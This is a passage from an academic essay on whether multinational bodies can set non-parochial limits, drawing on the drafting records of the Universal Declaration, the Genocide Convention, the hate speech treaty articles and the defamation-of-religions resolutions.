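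Cohen replies that this confuses two ideas. Justificatory minimalism is the view that a list of norms should be presented without tying it to any one religion or philosophy. Substantive minimalism is the view that the list should include little beyond bodily security. The first might well lead to the second if drafters had to search existing doctrines for points they already share. Cohen thinks drafters should instead work out a reasonable standard independently and leave adherents of each tradition to find their own grounds for accepting it.

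A tradition may have to develop before it can accept a shared norm for its own reasons. The Catholic Church used to teach that "error has no rights", and tolerated other religions only where it lacked the power to do otherwise. At the Second Vatican Council, in the 1960s, it accepted religious freedom as a matter of principle. It justified the change by reinterpreting human dignity, which had always been central to its doctrine. Before the council, a list of norms that traditions already shared would have left out religious freedom.

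Cohen's method allows a longer list, but the people who work out the standard may build their own outlook into it. To keep particular traditions from shaping the result, he imagines an agreement between peoples who know that their traditions differ but not what each one teaches. But the arrangement, like Rawls's veil of ignorance, would not remove any prejudice that all the parties share.

A fairly short list may be desirable anyway for decisions about exclusion. Cohen thinks the standards for judging every society should demand less than full justice, partly because reasonable people disagree about justice and partly because societies have some claim to govern themselves. On this view, a society can be unjust without warranting criticism from outsiders. If tolerance should restrain criticism, it should restrain exclusion even more. A body might have to conclude that a value system is badly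 mistaken but that its holders should still get their share.

### A ban on cruelty in three traditions

Another objection is that people may accept the same words and mean different things by them. Kurt Riezler warned in the UNESCO volume that any totalitarian leader could accept a bill that made rights conditional on duties to the state, and would then enforce the duties and ignore the rights. Sincere members can also interpret the same words differently.

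Imagine a body whose members all accept the rule "exclude value systems that practise cruelty". A liberal member accepts it because cruelty overrides people's control of their own lives. A Confucian member follows an argument that Cohen sketches, in which people have obligations to their families and others, and torture leaves them less able to fulfil them. A Buddhist member appeals to reverence for life and to *sila*, which the Thai activist Sulak Sivaraksa, quoted in Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996), explains as "the ability not to exploit oneself or others". All three traditions have adherents who would argue differently, but if each member relies only on the reason given here, they might rule as follows:

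| Practice | Liberal member | Confucian member | Buddhist member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing prisoners | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Painful ordeals that adults choose to undergo | Admit | Exclude if the injuries stop people meeting their obligations | Exclude |
| Making animals fight for sport | Admit | Admit | Exclude |

If the body considered only torture, it might not discover that its members understood the rule differently. They disagree about voluntary ordeals. The liberal treats protection from cruelty as a right, so its holder can waive it. The Confucian needs to know what injuries the ordeals cause before judging them. The Buddhist thinks consent does not settle the matter, because people can exploit themselves.

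One remedy is for members to rule on sample cases before they adopt the wording, so that they discover many of their disagreements while they can still redraft. But nobody can foresee every case, and critics of agreement without shared reasons argue that such a body has no common purpose to consult when a new case comes up.

Sunstein's answer is to reason by analogy. Members start with cases on which they all have firm views, look for a modest principle that explains those views, and ask whether it covers the new case. They might all agree that torture is cruel and that a monk's fast is not. One difference is that the monk can stop at any time and comes to no lasting harm. The body could therefore admit a community that practises ordeals, provided participants can also stop at any time and suffer no lasting injury. The liberal can accept this because participants stay in control, and the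 Confucian because participants can still meet their obligations. The Buddhist may regard such an ordeal as closer to religious discipline than to exploitation.

Analogies can also reflect prejudice. Sunstein points out that people once took for granted that regulating homosexual conduct was like regulating incest, a comparison that later became sharply contested. A multinational body is more likely to question such a comparison if the prejudice behind it is local.

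Cohen offers another way to handle new cases, by agreeing on a reason that lies between the list and the deeper philosophies. He interprets human rights as the conditions for being a member of a society, meaning someone whose interests its institutions take into account. People who accepted this could argue about whether a new practice treats anyone's good as if it did not count. They would share a reason for the norms, so Cohen is closer to Rawls here than to Maritain, though he quotes Maritain with approval.

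Neither method settles the case of the fighting animals. The body's members can reason by analogy only if they agree on which similarities matter, and they disagree about whether an animal's pain resembles a prisoner's in the relevant way. Cohen's approach does not establish whether an animal could count as a member. The body would have to vote on the question, and one side would lose outright.

Sunstein is not very worried about people who lose in court when judges give narrow reasons. They "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has rejected their deeper convictions and they may win a later case. If a multinational body permanently excluded a value system, the people who hold it would have no later chance to win unless the body let them apply again.

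## Who proposed the global norms: the drafting records

Agreement on norms would count for less if a few powerful governments had written them and everyone else had only signed. Scholars disagree about how far this is true of human rights. Some argue that diverse bodies originate norms, because delegates from smaller countries propose things the great powers had not considered or did not want. Others argue that such bodies ratify what their powerful members have already decided, and that a long list of signatories only makes the result look universal. Much of the debate concerns the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948 and whose drafters left unusually full records.

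### How historians trace a clause

To find out who proposed a clause, a historian compares successive drafts to see where the wording first appears, then reads the minutes of the meeting where it was introduced. The historian can usually learn from the minutes which delegate moved the amendment, but is less likely to learn whether the delegate borrowed the wording or who argued for it in private.

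Article 1 of the Declaration begins "All human beings are born free and equal", where earlier drafts had "all men". Most accounts credit the change to Hansa Mehta, an Indian independence campaigner and one of two women on the Commission on Human Rights. Verfassungsblog's *Hansa Mehta* (2024) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that without her, people would be speaking of the rights of man.

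According to the minutes quoted in National History Day's *The Gender Equality*, a student project, the Soviet delegate, Koretsky, objected to "all men" at the drafting committee's first session in 1947. Another delegate called the problem insoluble because he could find no other word. Mehta took up the objection at the Commission's next session and added that "like brothers" might also exclude women. Susan Waltz, in *Building the ‘Cooperative Council’*, credits delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark with finally getting "all men" replaced. Mehta won only half of her argument, since Article 1 still contains the phrase "in a spirit of brotherhood", although Verfassungsblog implies that this was removed too.

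The pressure did come from outside the main Western powers, since none of these delegates represented the United States, Britain or France, but one person is usually given too much of the credit.

### Who took part in 1948

Milestone Documents' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* lists the 18 member states of the Commission on Human Rights. Five were Western: the United States, Britain, France, Belgium and Australia. Five were Asian: China, India, Iran, Lebanon and the Philippines. Three were Latin American: Chile, Panama and Uruguay. Egypt was the only African member. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Byelorussia and Ukraine held the other four seats, but Byelorussia and Ukraine were Soviet republics and so not independent members.

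Its three officers were Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Zhang Pengjun of China. According to Waltz, they met in Roosevelt's apartment to plan a draft and spent much of the afternoon discussing philosophy, with Malik defending natural rights and Zhang a Confucian approach. A larger drafting committee took over, which according to the United Nations consisted of Australia, Chile, China, France, Lebanon, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

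In the autumn of 1948, the draft went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, where delegates from all the member states could propose amendments. The United Nations' *Cent-quatre-vingtième séance plénière* (1948) records the report that Malik, the committee's chairman, gave to the full Assembly. He said the committee had met 85 times and sub-committees another 20. The committee had adopted 18 of the 29 articles without opposition. Of 1,233 "individual votes", 88% were in favour and less than 4% against.

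Other accounts give different figures. A journal published by the U.S. Department of State (2008) gives 81 meetings and nearly 1,400 votes. Malik's total of 1,233 also seems to count each delegation's vote separately, because it comes to about 43 votes for each of the 29 articles, which is what a single final ballot on each would produce. If the total covers only those final ballots, the 88% measures support for wording that had already survived the debate and leaves out the proposals that lost.

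The Assembly then adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) shows that Honduras and Yemen, the other two of the UN's 58 members, did not vote. The abstainers were Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia.

Only four of the Assembly's 58 members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia, which voted in favour, and South Africa, where a white minority ruled. The historian Roland Burke writes on the website Rorotoko that European empires still governed much of Asia and Africa, so the Assembly represented only part of the world it claimed to speak for. The lack of opposing votes therefore cannot show what most colonised peoples thought.

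The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, wanted to deny fascist groups the right to hold meetings. He complained to the Assembly that the Third Committee had rejected this on the pretext that fascism was hard to define. Three years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, a fairly diverse body was unwilling to include even this exclusion in its list of rights.

### What smaller states contributed

The great powers had not planned a declaration. Their 1944 draft of the UN Charter mentioned human rights once. Kathryn Sikkink (2015), in *Latin America’s Protagonist Role in Human Rights*, argues that Latin American governments did the most to change this. They had 20 of the 50 delegations at the 1945 San Francisco conference. The final Charter referred to human rights seven times and mandated a human rights commission. The British government credited the Latin American bloc with changing the US position.

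Sikkink uses this history to argue against the theories that human rights served the purposes of powerful states or gave them a way to feel superior to weaker ones. In either case, powerful states should have promoted the idea, but they resisted it. Sikkink also reports that a minority within the US government already agreed with the Latin Americans, which gave them an ally inside the strongest country. The smaller states did not get everything they wanted. Uruguay proposed a way to suspend countries that persistently violated human rights, but the Charter only required the UN to promote and encourage respect for those rights.

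Latin American influence on the Declaration itself is clearest in rights such as those to education, food and health care. John Humphrey, the Canadian official who wrote the first outline, worked from drafts that governments and private groups had sent in. The historian Johannes Morsink, whom Sikkink quotes, concluded that almost all of Humphrey's ideas for social, economic and cultural rights came from Latin American socialism, through bills submitted by Panama and Chile. However, a committee convened by the American Law Institute, a lawyers' organisation in the United States, had written Panama's bill, although the committee's members came from several countries.

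The case for Article 8, the right to an effective remedy in national courts, is stronger. Sikkink credits it mainly to Mexico, Cuba and Chile. She thinks it probably came from *amparo*, a procedure in some Latin American countries that lets people ask a court for protection against official acts that violate their rights. Habeas corpus, the nearest equivalent in common-law countries, covers only unlawful detention. Malik's speech supports her attribution, because in it he credits Mexico with a change to draft article 9, which became Article 8.

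People outside the West often adapt a global norm to fit local ones, which Amitav Acharya, cited in *Latin America and the Responsibility to Protect*, calls "localization". With Article 8, a local procedure instead became a global norm, which matters for the dispute about origins.

Waltz describes two exchanges that come closest to what supporters of a diverse body hope for. In one, Saudi Arabia's delegate wanted the article on marriage to refer to people of "legal marriageable age" instead of "full age". That wording would have let a government set the age as low as it liked. Pakistan's delegate objected that the original wording more clearly expressed the aim of preventing child marriage and marriage without consent, and the committee kept it. In the other, someone suggested allowing for cultural practices in the article on torture, and the Philippine delegate argued that cultural differences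 could not account for torture.

In both cases, a delegate from outside the West helped defeat an exception for local custom. The marriage debate also shows that a delegate who challenges another country's custom need not come from a very different culture, since Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were both Muslim countries. But Waltz adds that many delegates argued openly for provisions tailored to their own parochial concerns. The varied membership therefore brought in more local prejudices as well as more people to question them.

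### Japan's racial equality proposal of 1919

The great powers risked little by giving way in 1948 because the Declaration was not legally binding. They had behaved differently at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, when Japan asked for a statement of equality in the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations. The commission that drafted the Covenant had 19 members, two from each of the five great powers and nine from smaller states.

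Naoko Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, reconstructed the negotiations from the minutes and diplomatic telegrams. The commission rejected Japan's first version of the proposal on 13 February. By 11 April, Japan had dropped the mention of race and asked only for a phrase in the preamble endorsing the "equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals".

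Seventeen members attended that day, and 11 voted for the amendment: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Czechoslovakia, Greece and Serbia. The chairman, President Woodrow Wilson of the United States, did not call for votes against it and ruled that it had failed because support was not unanimous.

Japanese and French delegates challenged the ruling on the grounds that the commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority. French newspapers made the same complaint, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919). In the president's defence, M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* describes the choice of Geneva as the only decision the commission reached by a single majority. But the president decided which matters could be exceptions, and the ruling let the United States block the amendment without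 openly opposing it.

Shimazu traces much of the opposition to Australia's premier, Billy Hughes, who faced an election and needed to please voters in a country that restricted non-white immigration. Britain opposed the amendment because its self-governing dominions feared that it would lead to free immigration. On 25 March, the other dominion premiers agreed to a compromise, but Hughes walked out. Britain would not overrule him, and the president cited the "strong opposition" in his ruling. The amendment therefore failed because of one country's local concerns, despite support from a majority drawn from three continents.

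The voting rule mattered as well as the chairman's power. Eleven votes out of 17 is 65%, so the amendment would also have failed under a two-thirds rule, by one vote. Such rules favour the existing arrangement. They guard against wrongful exclusion when a body starts by admitting everyone, but they make it harder to admit people who are already shut out, as Asian immigrants were in 1919.

Shimazu concludes that Japan's government wanted to secure its standing as a great power and to end discrimination against Japanese emigrants, and did not originally mean to demand equality for all races. Those motives are no reason to reject the principle, since a self-interested member can propose a norm that survives scrutiny by outsiders. The French delegate called the principle one of indisputable justice.

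### The new majority of the 1960s

Decolonisation changed who could win such votes. By the end of 1965, the UN had 117 members, twice as many as in 1948, and more than 30 of them were African. In 1962, after a group of African states pressed for action, the General Assembly called for a treaty against racial discrimination. It adopted the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination in December 1965.

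In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), the historian Steven Jensen credits much of that decade's progress to a few states that most histories had overlooked, including Jamaica, Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines. They helped shape the convention as well as voting for it. The convention created a committee of experts, the first of its kind under a UN human rights treaty, to examine governments' reports. Individuals could also complain to the committee if their state had accepted the procedure. In Jensen's account, this precedent made it easier to include similar procedures in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted a year later.

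Christian Reus-Smit, in *Individual Rights and the Making of the International System* (2013), finds that postcolonial states had been shaping that Covenant and its companion on economic, social and cultural rights since the early 1950s. He argues that several of them strongly supported civil and political rights and used them to attack colonial rule, arguing that people could not enjoy individual rights while an empire governed them. His account contradicts the common assumption that these states cared about economic rights and left civil and political rights to the West. Both Covenants begin with a right of peoples to self-determination, which the colonial powers had resisted. Waltz notes that the much larger UN of 1966 approved both treaties unanimously.

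The ban on racial discrimination therefore came before four bodies with very different memberships:

| Year | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | League of Nations commission, 19 members | A weakened clause wins 11 of 17 votes and fails |
| 1944 | Four great powers drafting the UN Charter | China proposes a clause and the other three reject it |
| 1948 | UN General Assembly, 58 members | The Declaration condemns racial discrimination but does not bind states |
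| 1965 | UN General Assembly, 117 members | A convention binds the states that join it |

This comparison resembles the recomposition test, but opinion changed along with the membership, so it cannot separate their effects. The crimes of Nazi Germany had discredited racial doctrines in many countries by 1948, so even a body with the membership of 1919 might have voted differently by then.

The new majority also had its own priorities. In 1962, the Assembly asked for a matching convention on religious intolerance, but governments never completed it and settled for a declaration in 1981. They acted much faster against racial discrimination, which many of the new states' citizens had suffered under colonial rule, than against religious intolerance, an issue that divided the members themselves.

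### Whether it matters who held the pen

Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-born legal scholar, doubts that lists of proposers prove much. In *Human Rights* (2002), Mutua argues that the rights themselves express Western liberalism and that the movement promoting them treats other cultures as needing reform. Hoover cites the book for the criticism that human rights have served to justify Western dominance and marginalise non-Western societies. On this view, a delegate's nationality reveals little, because the delegates from Asia belonged to an elite that had absorbed Western ideas; Malik had a doctorate from Harvard and Zhang had one from Columbia.

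This is a serious objection, and it is the same problem as recruiting several panels from one pool. But a Western education did not make delegates agree with each other or with Western governments. Malik and Zhang disagreed in Roosevelt's apartment, and Mehta, who had studied at the London School of Economics, went to jail three times for opposing British rule. The objection is more convincing when applied to people whom nobody consulted, such as a villager in India who might not have recognised Mehta's outlook or Roosevelt's.

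Samuel Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010) argues that the Declaration had little influence in the 1940s, that anticolonial movements mainly wanted self-government, and that human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, when activists had lost faith in other political ideals. If Moyn is right, the drafters' identities do little to explain why these norms became so influential. Jensen replies that the 1970s movement relied on law and institutions that states from the global South had helped build in the 1960s. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Moyn is mostly explaining a popular movement and Jensen a body of law. The law matters more for the proposal to let a diverse body set limits, because the question is what such a body will write.

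Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, connects a norm's origin to its ratification by dividing its life into three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments to accept the norm. Once enough states have accepted it, often about a third, it reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly as other governments join to gain legitimacy or avoid embarrassment. Finally, people take it for granted. The entrepreneurs may come from anywhere, but the norm is unlikely to reach the tipping point unless the states whose cooperation is most needed accept it.

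The drafting records fit this model fairly well. Latin American delegates persuaded a reluctant United States in 1945, but Japan had failed to do so in 1919. The second stage also affects how much a large vote proves, since 48 votes in favour are not 48 independent judgments if governments join because others have.

### What authorship proves about parochialism

Whether a limit is parochial depends on whether it survives scrutiny, so knowing who wrote it does not settle the question. In *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, the jurist Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade attributes the Declaration's authority mainly to the recognition it later gained across cultures. Such recognition is better evidence than authorship, provided that the people who gave it were free to object.

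The records are more useful for judging whether a varied membership changes a text. The American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man allows a rough comparison. The countries of the Americas adopted it in the spring of 1948, and no state from Asia, Africa or the Soviet bloc took part. Sikkink finds that it contains every right in the Universal Declaration, plus a right of petition and ten articles on duties. The two groups of drafters shared sources and influenced each other, so this was not an independent test. Still, it gives little reason to think that a global membership was necessary to produce the list of rights.

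The UN's global membership had more effect on who the rights covered. The preamble of the American Declaration kept "All men are born free and equal", which the UN drafters replaced. According to Waltz, the Soviet bloc got "everyone" or "no one" into nearly every article, and Egypt's delegate supplied the preamble's words extending the rights to people in colonies.

These changes helped people who had a delegate to speak for them. Mehta could object on behalf of women, and Egypt on behalf of the colonised. Other groups had no such advocate, and the Declaration's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination does not mention disability or sexual orientation, though it ends with "other status".

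## What bargaining did to the limits: genocide, hate speech and insults to religion

The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention a day before the Universal Declaration. Delegates had argued at length for protecting political groups and for banning the destruction of a people's culture, but the final text does neither.

Critics of negotiated limits say that members trade votes, which should lengthen the list of bans, as it did in the model with three blocs. Critics also say that members settle for the lowest common denominator, which should have the opposite effect and shorten the list to bans that no important member minds.

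### Political groups and the price of unanimity

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who lost most of his family in the Holocaust, coined the word "genocide" in 1944. In 1947, he and two other experts helped the UN Secretariat write a first draft of the Genocide Convention. That draft protected racial, national, linguistic, religious and political groups (Lippman, 2001, *Genocide*). A committee of seven states removed linguistic groups. The draft then went to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions and gives every member state a seat.

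The Sixth Committee first voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to protect political groups. At the request of the United States, it later reversed that decision by 22 to 6, with 12 abstentions. The United States had been the main supporter of including these groups, but its delegate now said that many states would refuse to join a convention that protected political groups.

Opponents argued that races, nations and religions are stable groups that people do not choose to join, while political movements are voluntary and short-lived. This argument fits the final text badly, since the convention protects religious groups even though people can change their religion. Eastern European and some Latin American delegates also said, more frankly, that the clause would make it harder for governments to deal with subversive movements at home.

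Soviet leaders, whom historians often blame for the omission, cared more about keeping forced labour and the confiscation of property out of the definition, according to Shaw's (2017) review of Anton Weiss-Wendt's *The Soviet Union and the Gutting of the Genocide Convention*. Britain and Latin American states rejected any mention of colonial genocide. The US State Department opposed listing the forced transfer of minorities, because the Allies had agreed in 1945 to the expulsion of millions of ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe.

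The American reversal is the closest thing to an open trade in the records. In United Nations' *Hundred and Thirty-Third Meeting* (1948), the US delegate, Ernest Gross, says that his delegation gave up coverage of political groups to win unanimous approval, and was surprised when the Soviet Union and others abstained. The committee approved the whole draft by 30 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. JTA's *U.S. Group Lauds Adoption of Genocide Convention; Hopes Britain Will Support It* attributes the abstentions to the Soviet bloc and Britain. The full Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 9 December, so the concession may have helped. But the United States did not ratify it until 1988, partly because opponents feared that racial segregation would expose the country to charges of genocide.

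The omission limited the genocide convictions of Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge executed, starved or worked to death almost a fifth of the population between 1975 and 1978, and they chose many of the victims for political reasons. A UN-backed court convicted surviving leaders of genocide in 2018, but only for crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. It had to treat the killing of the Khmer majority as crimes against humanity.

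### Cultural genocide

Article III of the draft covered cultural genocide, meaning acts intended to destroy a group's language, religion or culture, such as banning its language in schools or destroying its libraries and places of worship. According to UN records, the Soviet and Chinese delegates on the seven-member committee wanted these acts in the main definition of genocide. The chairman feared that this would create another obstacle to the convention, since many governments opposed the idea. The committee gave cultural genocide a separate article, and the Soviet delegate later complained that this made it easier to drop.

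The Sixth Committee dropped cultural genocide from the draft convention on 25 October 1948 by 25 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions and 13 delegations absent. Getty's *Cultural Genocide* sets out the debate. Denmark's delegate said it would show no sense of proportion to put "mass murders in gas chambers and the closing of libraries" in the same convention. Brazil, Peru and the Netherlands found the concept too new and vague. About a dozen states wanted the UN to deal with it elsewhere, as a matter of human rights.

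These reasons were respectable, but several delegates also revealed what their governments feared. Sweden's delegate asked whether converting the Lapps to Christianity might count as cultural genocide. Brazil's defended a state's right to seek some cultural uniformity by legal means, and South Africa's warned against protecting the customs of "primitive" groups, citing cannibalism. Canada's had instructions to oppose the entire convention if Article III stayed in. Getty attributes the result mainly to colonial powers and countries that had displaced indigenous peoples.

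The nine states that argued for the article, all from the developing world or the Soviet bloc, also had interests of their own. Pakistan's delegate spoke of 35 million people outside its borders who faced "cultural extinction", plainly meaning Muslims in India, which opposed the article. Pakistan's own wording, in United Nations' *Amendment to article III of the draft Convention* (1948), covered forced conversion and the desecration of places of worship. Egypt's delegate said that the crime was then taking place in the Holy Land. As with Japan's proposal in 1919, these motives do not discredit the norm.

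The committee still banned one act from the cultural list, the forcible transfer of a group's children. Greece persuaded it to do so while trying to recover 28,000 children whom it accused communists of taking abroad. Mundorff (2025), in *The Genocide Case Against Putin is Stronger Than You Probably Think*, argues from this that the drafters never excluded cultural genocide as such. Mundorff counts only three delegates who thought that taking children was purely a physical form of genocide. The committee also rejected, by 36 to 11, a Soviet amendment to limit the crime to acts aimed at physical destruction. On this reading, the vote on Article III removed only attacks on language, objects and buildings.

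The International Court of Justice takes the opposite view, that the drafters dropped cultural genocide. Mundorff's evidence shows that they kept part of the concept. But the chairman had told delegates that they were deciding whether to include cultural genocide in the convention, and some on the losing side understood the result as a decision to exclude it. Poland's delegate complained on 2 December that the majority had greatly reduced the convention's scope by rejecting his country's proposal on the destruction of art and culture.

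The Genocide Convention therefore fits the second charge much better than the first. Governments removed the acts they feared being accused of, which narrowed the limit. A more uniform body might have removed less. Western states supplied much of the opposition to Article III, the ban on cultural destruction, but they might have kept political groups if they hadn't needed to satisfy the Soviet bloc. The Soviet bloc and its allies on Article III would have kept that ban and probably left out political groups. The diverse body left out both protections. The sides did not divide quite this neatly, since Brazil opposed both, but the case shows how a varied membership can accumulate exemptions in the same way that vote trading accumulates bans.

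Getty thinks the Assembly of the 1970s or 1980s, with its many former colonies, would have given Article III far more support. Later evidence is mixed. In 2007 the Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 143 votes to 4, and the four opponents, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had all opposed Article III in 1948. But negotiators had already deleted the phrase "cultural genocide" from the draft declaration. Schabas points out in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* that the conference that created the International Criminal Court in 1998 also did not change the 1948 definition of genocide.

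States have filled some of the gaps in other ways. Schabas describes how the law on crimes against humanity, which once applied only in connection with war, came to cover peacetime atrocities in the 1990s. *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates* argues that other branches of law now cover so much of what the genocide definition leaves out that nobody needs to redefine genocide. A narrow limit does less damage when later bodies can add to it, but they could not do so after a permanent division of resources.

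### How consensus can hide power

The unanimous vote of 9 December does not show Canada's threat or the American concession. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) explains how such agreement can hide the influence of powerful states. Steinberg studied the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, which decide by consensus. A proposal passes if no member present formally objects, so in theory the smallest country can block a proposal from the largest.

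Steinberg distinguishes two kinds of bargaining under this rule. In law-based bargaining, members rely on their formal right to object, and the results tend to be fairly balanced and to leave nobody worse off. In power-based bargaining, strong states use advantages that do not come from the rules, such as the size of their markets. Steinberg calls this an invisible weighting of the process. He finds that members have opened rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining but closed them, when the binding commitments are made, with power-based bargaining.

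The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, is the clearest case. The United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization, whose agreements came as a single package, including rules on patents and services. They then left the old GATT. Any country that rejected the package would have lost the old agreement's guarantee of equal treatment in the world's two largest markets.

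Suppose an existing settlement is worth 10 to a weak bloc. The strong blocs propose a new one that bans a practice the weak bloc values, so it would be worth only 7 to that bloc. They also announce that they are leaving the old settlement, which would be worth only 4 to the weak bloc without them. The weak bloc therefore doesn't object, and the minutes record a consensus, although the bloc would have preferred no change.

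Powerful states could demand weighted votes, but Steinberg argues that the consensus rule serves them well. Weaker members reveal in discussions what they would resist, and powerful states can use this information when they draft proposals. The rule also lets everyone keep claiming that states are equal, which is why Steinberg calls it "organized hypocrisy".

This account comes from trade, where a state with a large market can put pressure on others by threatening to withhold access. Human rights negotiators have less to withhold, although donors can reward votes with aid. A settlement over the resources of the future would be more like trade, because a strong party could threaten to take what it wanted outside the settlement.

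### Hate speech: a broad ban with exits

The list of limits grew in the case of hate speech. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The article is unusual in a treaty of individual rights because it requires governments to restrict something.

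The Soviet bloc pressed for such a ban from the start. The memory of Nazi propaganda was a strong reason for the ban, which also suited governments that censored their critics. Eleanor Roosevelt warned in the Commission on Human Rights that governments would use the clause to punish all criticism as religious or national hostility.

The wording became broader as more states joined the negotiations. United Nations records include a 1948 proposal that would have banned only advocacy that incited people to violate the rights in the Covenant. The Commission's later draft covered incitement to "hatred and violence". In 1961, the Third Committee replaced this with "discrimination, hostility or violence", so incitement to hostility alone was enough for a ban. The committee adopted the article by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions. Western states cast most of the votes against it.

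In United Nations' *Third Committee, 1084th Meeting* (1961), a delegate speaking for the Scandinavian countries objected that one country might condemn as war propaganda what another praised. He also thought that a phrase such as "incitement to hostility" was easy to misconstrue. Support for a ban on war propaganda extended beyond the Soviet bloc. In United Nations' *Third Committee, 1083rd Meeting* (1961), Nicaragua's delegate argued that small countries had no defence against war propaganda from large ones.

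The same division appeared in 1963, when the Third Committee approved a declaration on racial discrimination by 89 votes to 0. All 17 abstentions came from Western states, according to the United Nations record. Ireland's delegate complained of an "avalanche of amendments" and said that the article on racist propaganda differed substantially between the language versions.

Article 4 of the 1965 convention went further than Article 20. It requires states to make it a crime to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, even without incitement, and to ban organisations that promote racial discrimination. To reassure governments worried about free speech, Nigeria offered a compromise under which states would act "with due regard" to the principles of the Universal Declaration. According to the United Nations record, one delegate conceded that an Argentine alternative had merits as legal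 drafting but opposed reopening a text that had taken so long to negotiate. Upper Volta's delegate supported the Nigerian wording and said that ending discrimination was vital to his country's unity and stability.

The compromise let one side say that "due regard" left free speech intact, and the other say that it merely told states to be careful when they enforced the ban. Many governments did not trust the phrase, so they joined the treaty with reservations or declarations that limited what they accepted. The United States refused any duty under either article to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Britain, France, Australia and Japan also qualified their acceptance of Article 4.

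This bargain produced a vaguer limit and left states ways to avoid it. A body of Western states would probably have written neither article, but that would not obviously have been better. The five Nordic countries opposed the whole of Article 20 in 1961, yet when they later joined the Covenant, they made reservations to its ban on war propaganda and accepted its ban on incitement to hatred. The Western majority's resistance may therefore have been partly parochial. Roosevelt's warning still stands, however, because a government can use a word like "hostility" to justify jailing its critics.

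Reservations let one state decline to punish speech that its neighbour punishes. A body deciding which value systems to exclude from a share of the resources could not copy this arrangement, because it would have to make a single decision about each value system.

### From "defamation of religions" to the Quran burnings

Article 20 protects people from hatred directed at their religion. In 1999, Pakistan asked the Commission on Human Rights to go further and condemn the "defamation of Islam". Pakistan was acting for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), an association of mostly Muslim states. Western members objected to singling out one faith, so the sponsors changed the title to "defamation of religions", and the Commission adopted the resolution without a vote. It did the same in 2000, but from 2001 opponents insisted on a vote.

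The sponsors pointed to discrimination against Muslims, which worsened in many countries after the attacks of September 2001, and later to the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad. Opponents replied that human rights protect believers, not beliefs, and that the resolutions lent support to blasphemy laws. Pakistan's own blasphemy law carries the death penalty, and accusers have often used it against Christians and Ahmadis, a minority whom the state does not recognise as Muslims.

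The General Assembly took up the issue in 2005. It voted as follows:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast for or against that were in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 101 | 53 | 20 | 66% |
| 2006 | 111 | 54 | 18 | 67% |
| 2007 | 108 | 51 | 25 | 68% |
| 2008 | 86 | 53 | 42 | 62% |
| 2009 | 80 | 61 | 42 | 57% |
| 2010 | 79 | 67 | 40 | 54% |

The resolutions of 2006 and 2007 would have passed even under a two-thirds rule. Support fell sharply in 2008, mainly because states switched from voting in favour to abstaining, and opposition then grew. In the Human Rights Council, the vote in March 2010 was only 20 to 17.

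In March 2011, the OIC and Western states agreed on a replacement, which the Council adopted by consensus as resolution 16/18. It drops the idea of defamation and deals with intolerance, discrimination and violence against people because of their religion or belief. It recommends education, dialogue and public criticism of intolerance, and the only speech it calls on states to criminalise is incitement to imminent violence. Two Pakistani politicians who had criticised their country's blasphemy law were murdered that winter, which may have made the old approach harder to defend.

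Resolution 16/18 is thinner than the texts it replaced, and better for it. It is also more precise than Article 20, since "imminent violence" leaves less room for abuse than "hostility". A Western body would have avoided the twelve-year detour but might have paid little attention to the discrimination Muslims were complaining about. A body of OIC members would probably have kept the ban on defamation. The diverse body wrote a better text than either probably would have. Still, "imminent violence" closely follows a test the US Supreme Court adopted in 1969, so Steinberg's account is a reason not to treat the consensus as proof that every member was persuaded.

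The disagreement returned in June 2023, when a man burned a Quran outside a Stockholm mosque. Pakistan obtained an urgent debate in the Human Rights Council, which voted 28 to 12, with 7 abstentions, to condemn the desecration of the Quran as a manifestation of religious hatred and to call on states to look for gaps in their laws that might hinder prosecution. India, China, South Africa and Ukraine voted in favour, while the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Costa Rica were among those against. The sponsors had regained a much larger majority than in 2010, though the Council's membership had changed and the new text did not mention defamation. In March 2024, the General Assembly voted 115 to 0, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution against Islamophobia that asked for a special envoy, whom the Secretary-General appointed in 2025.

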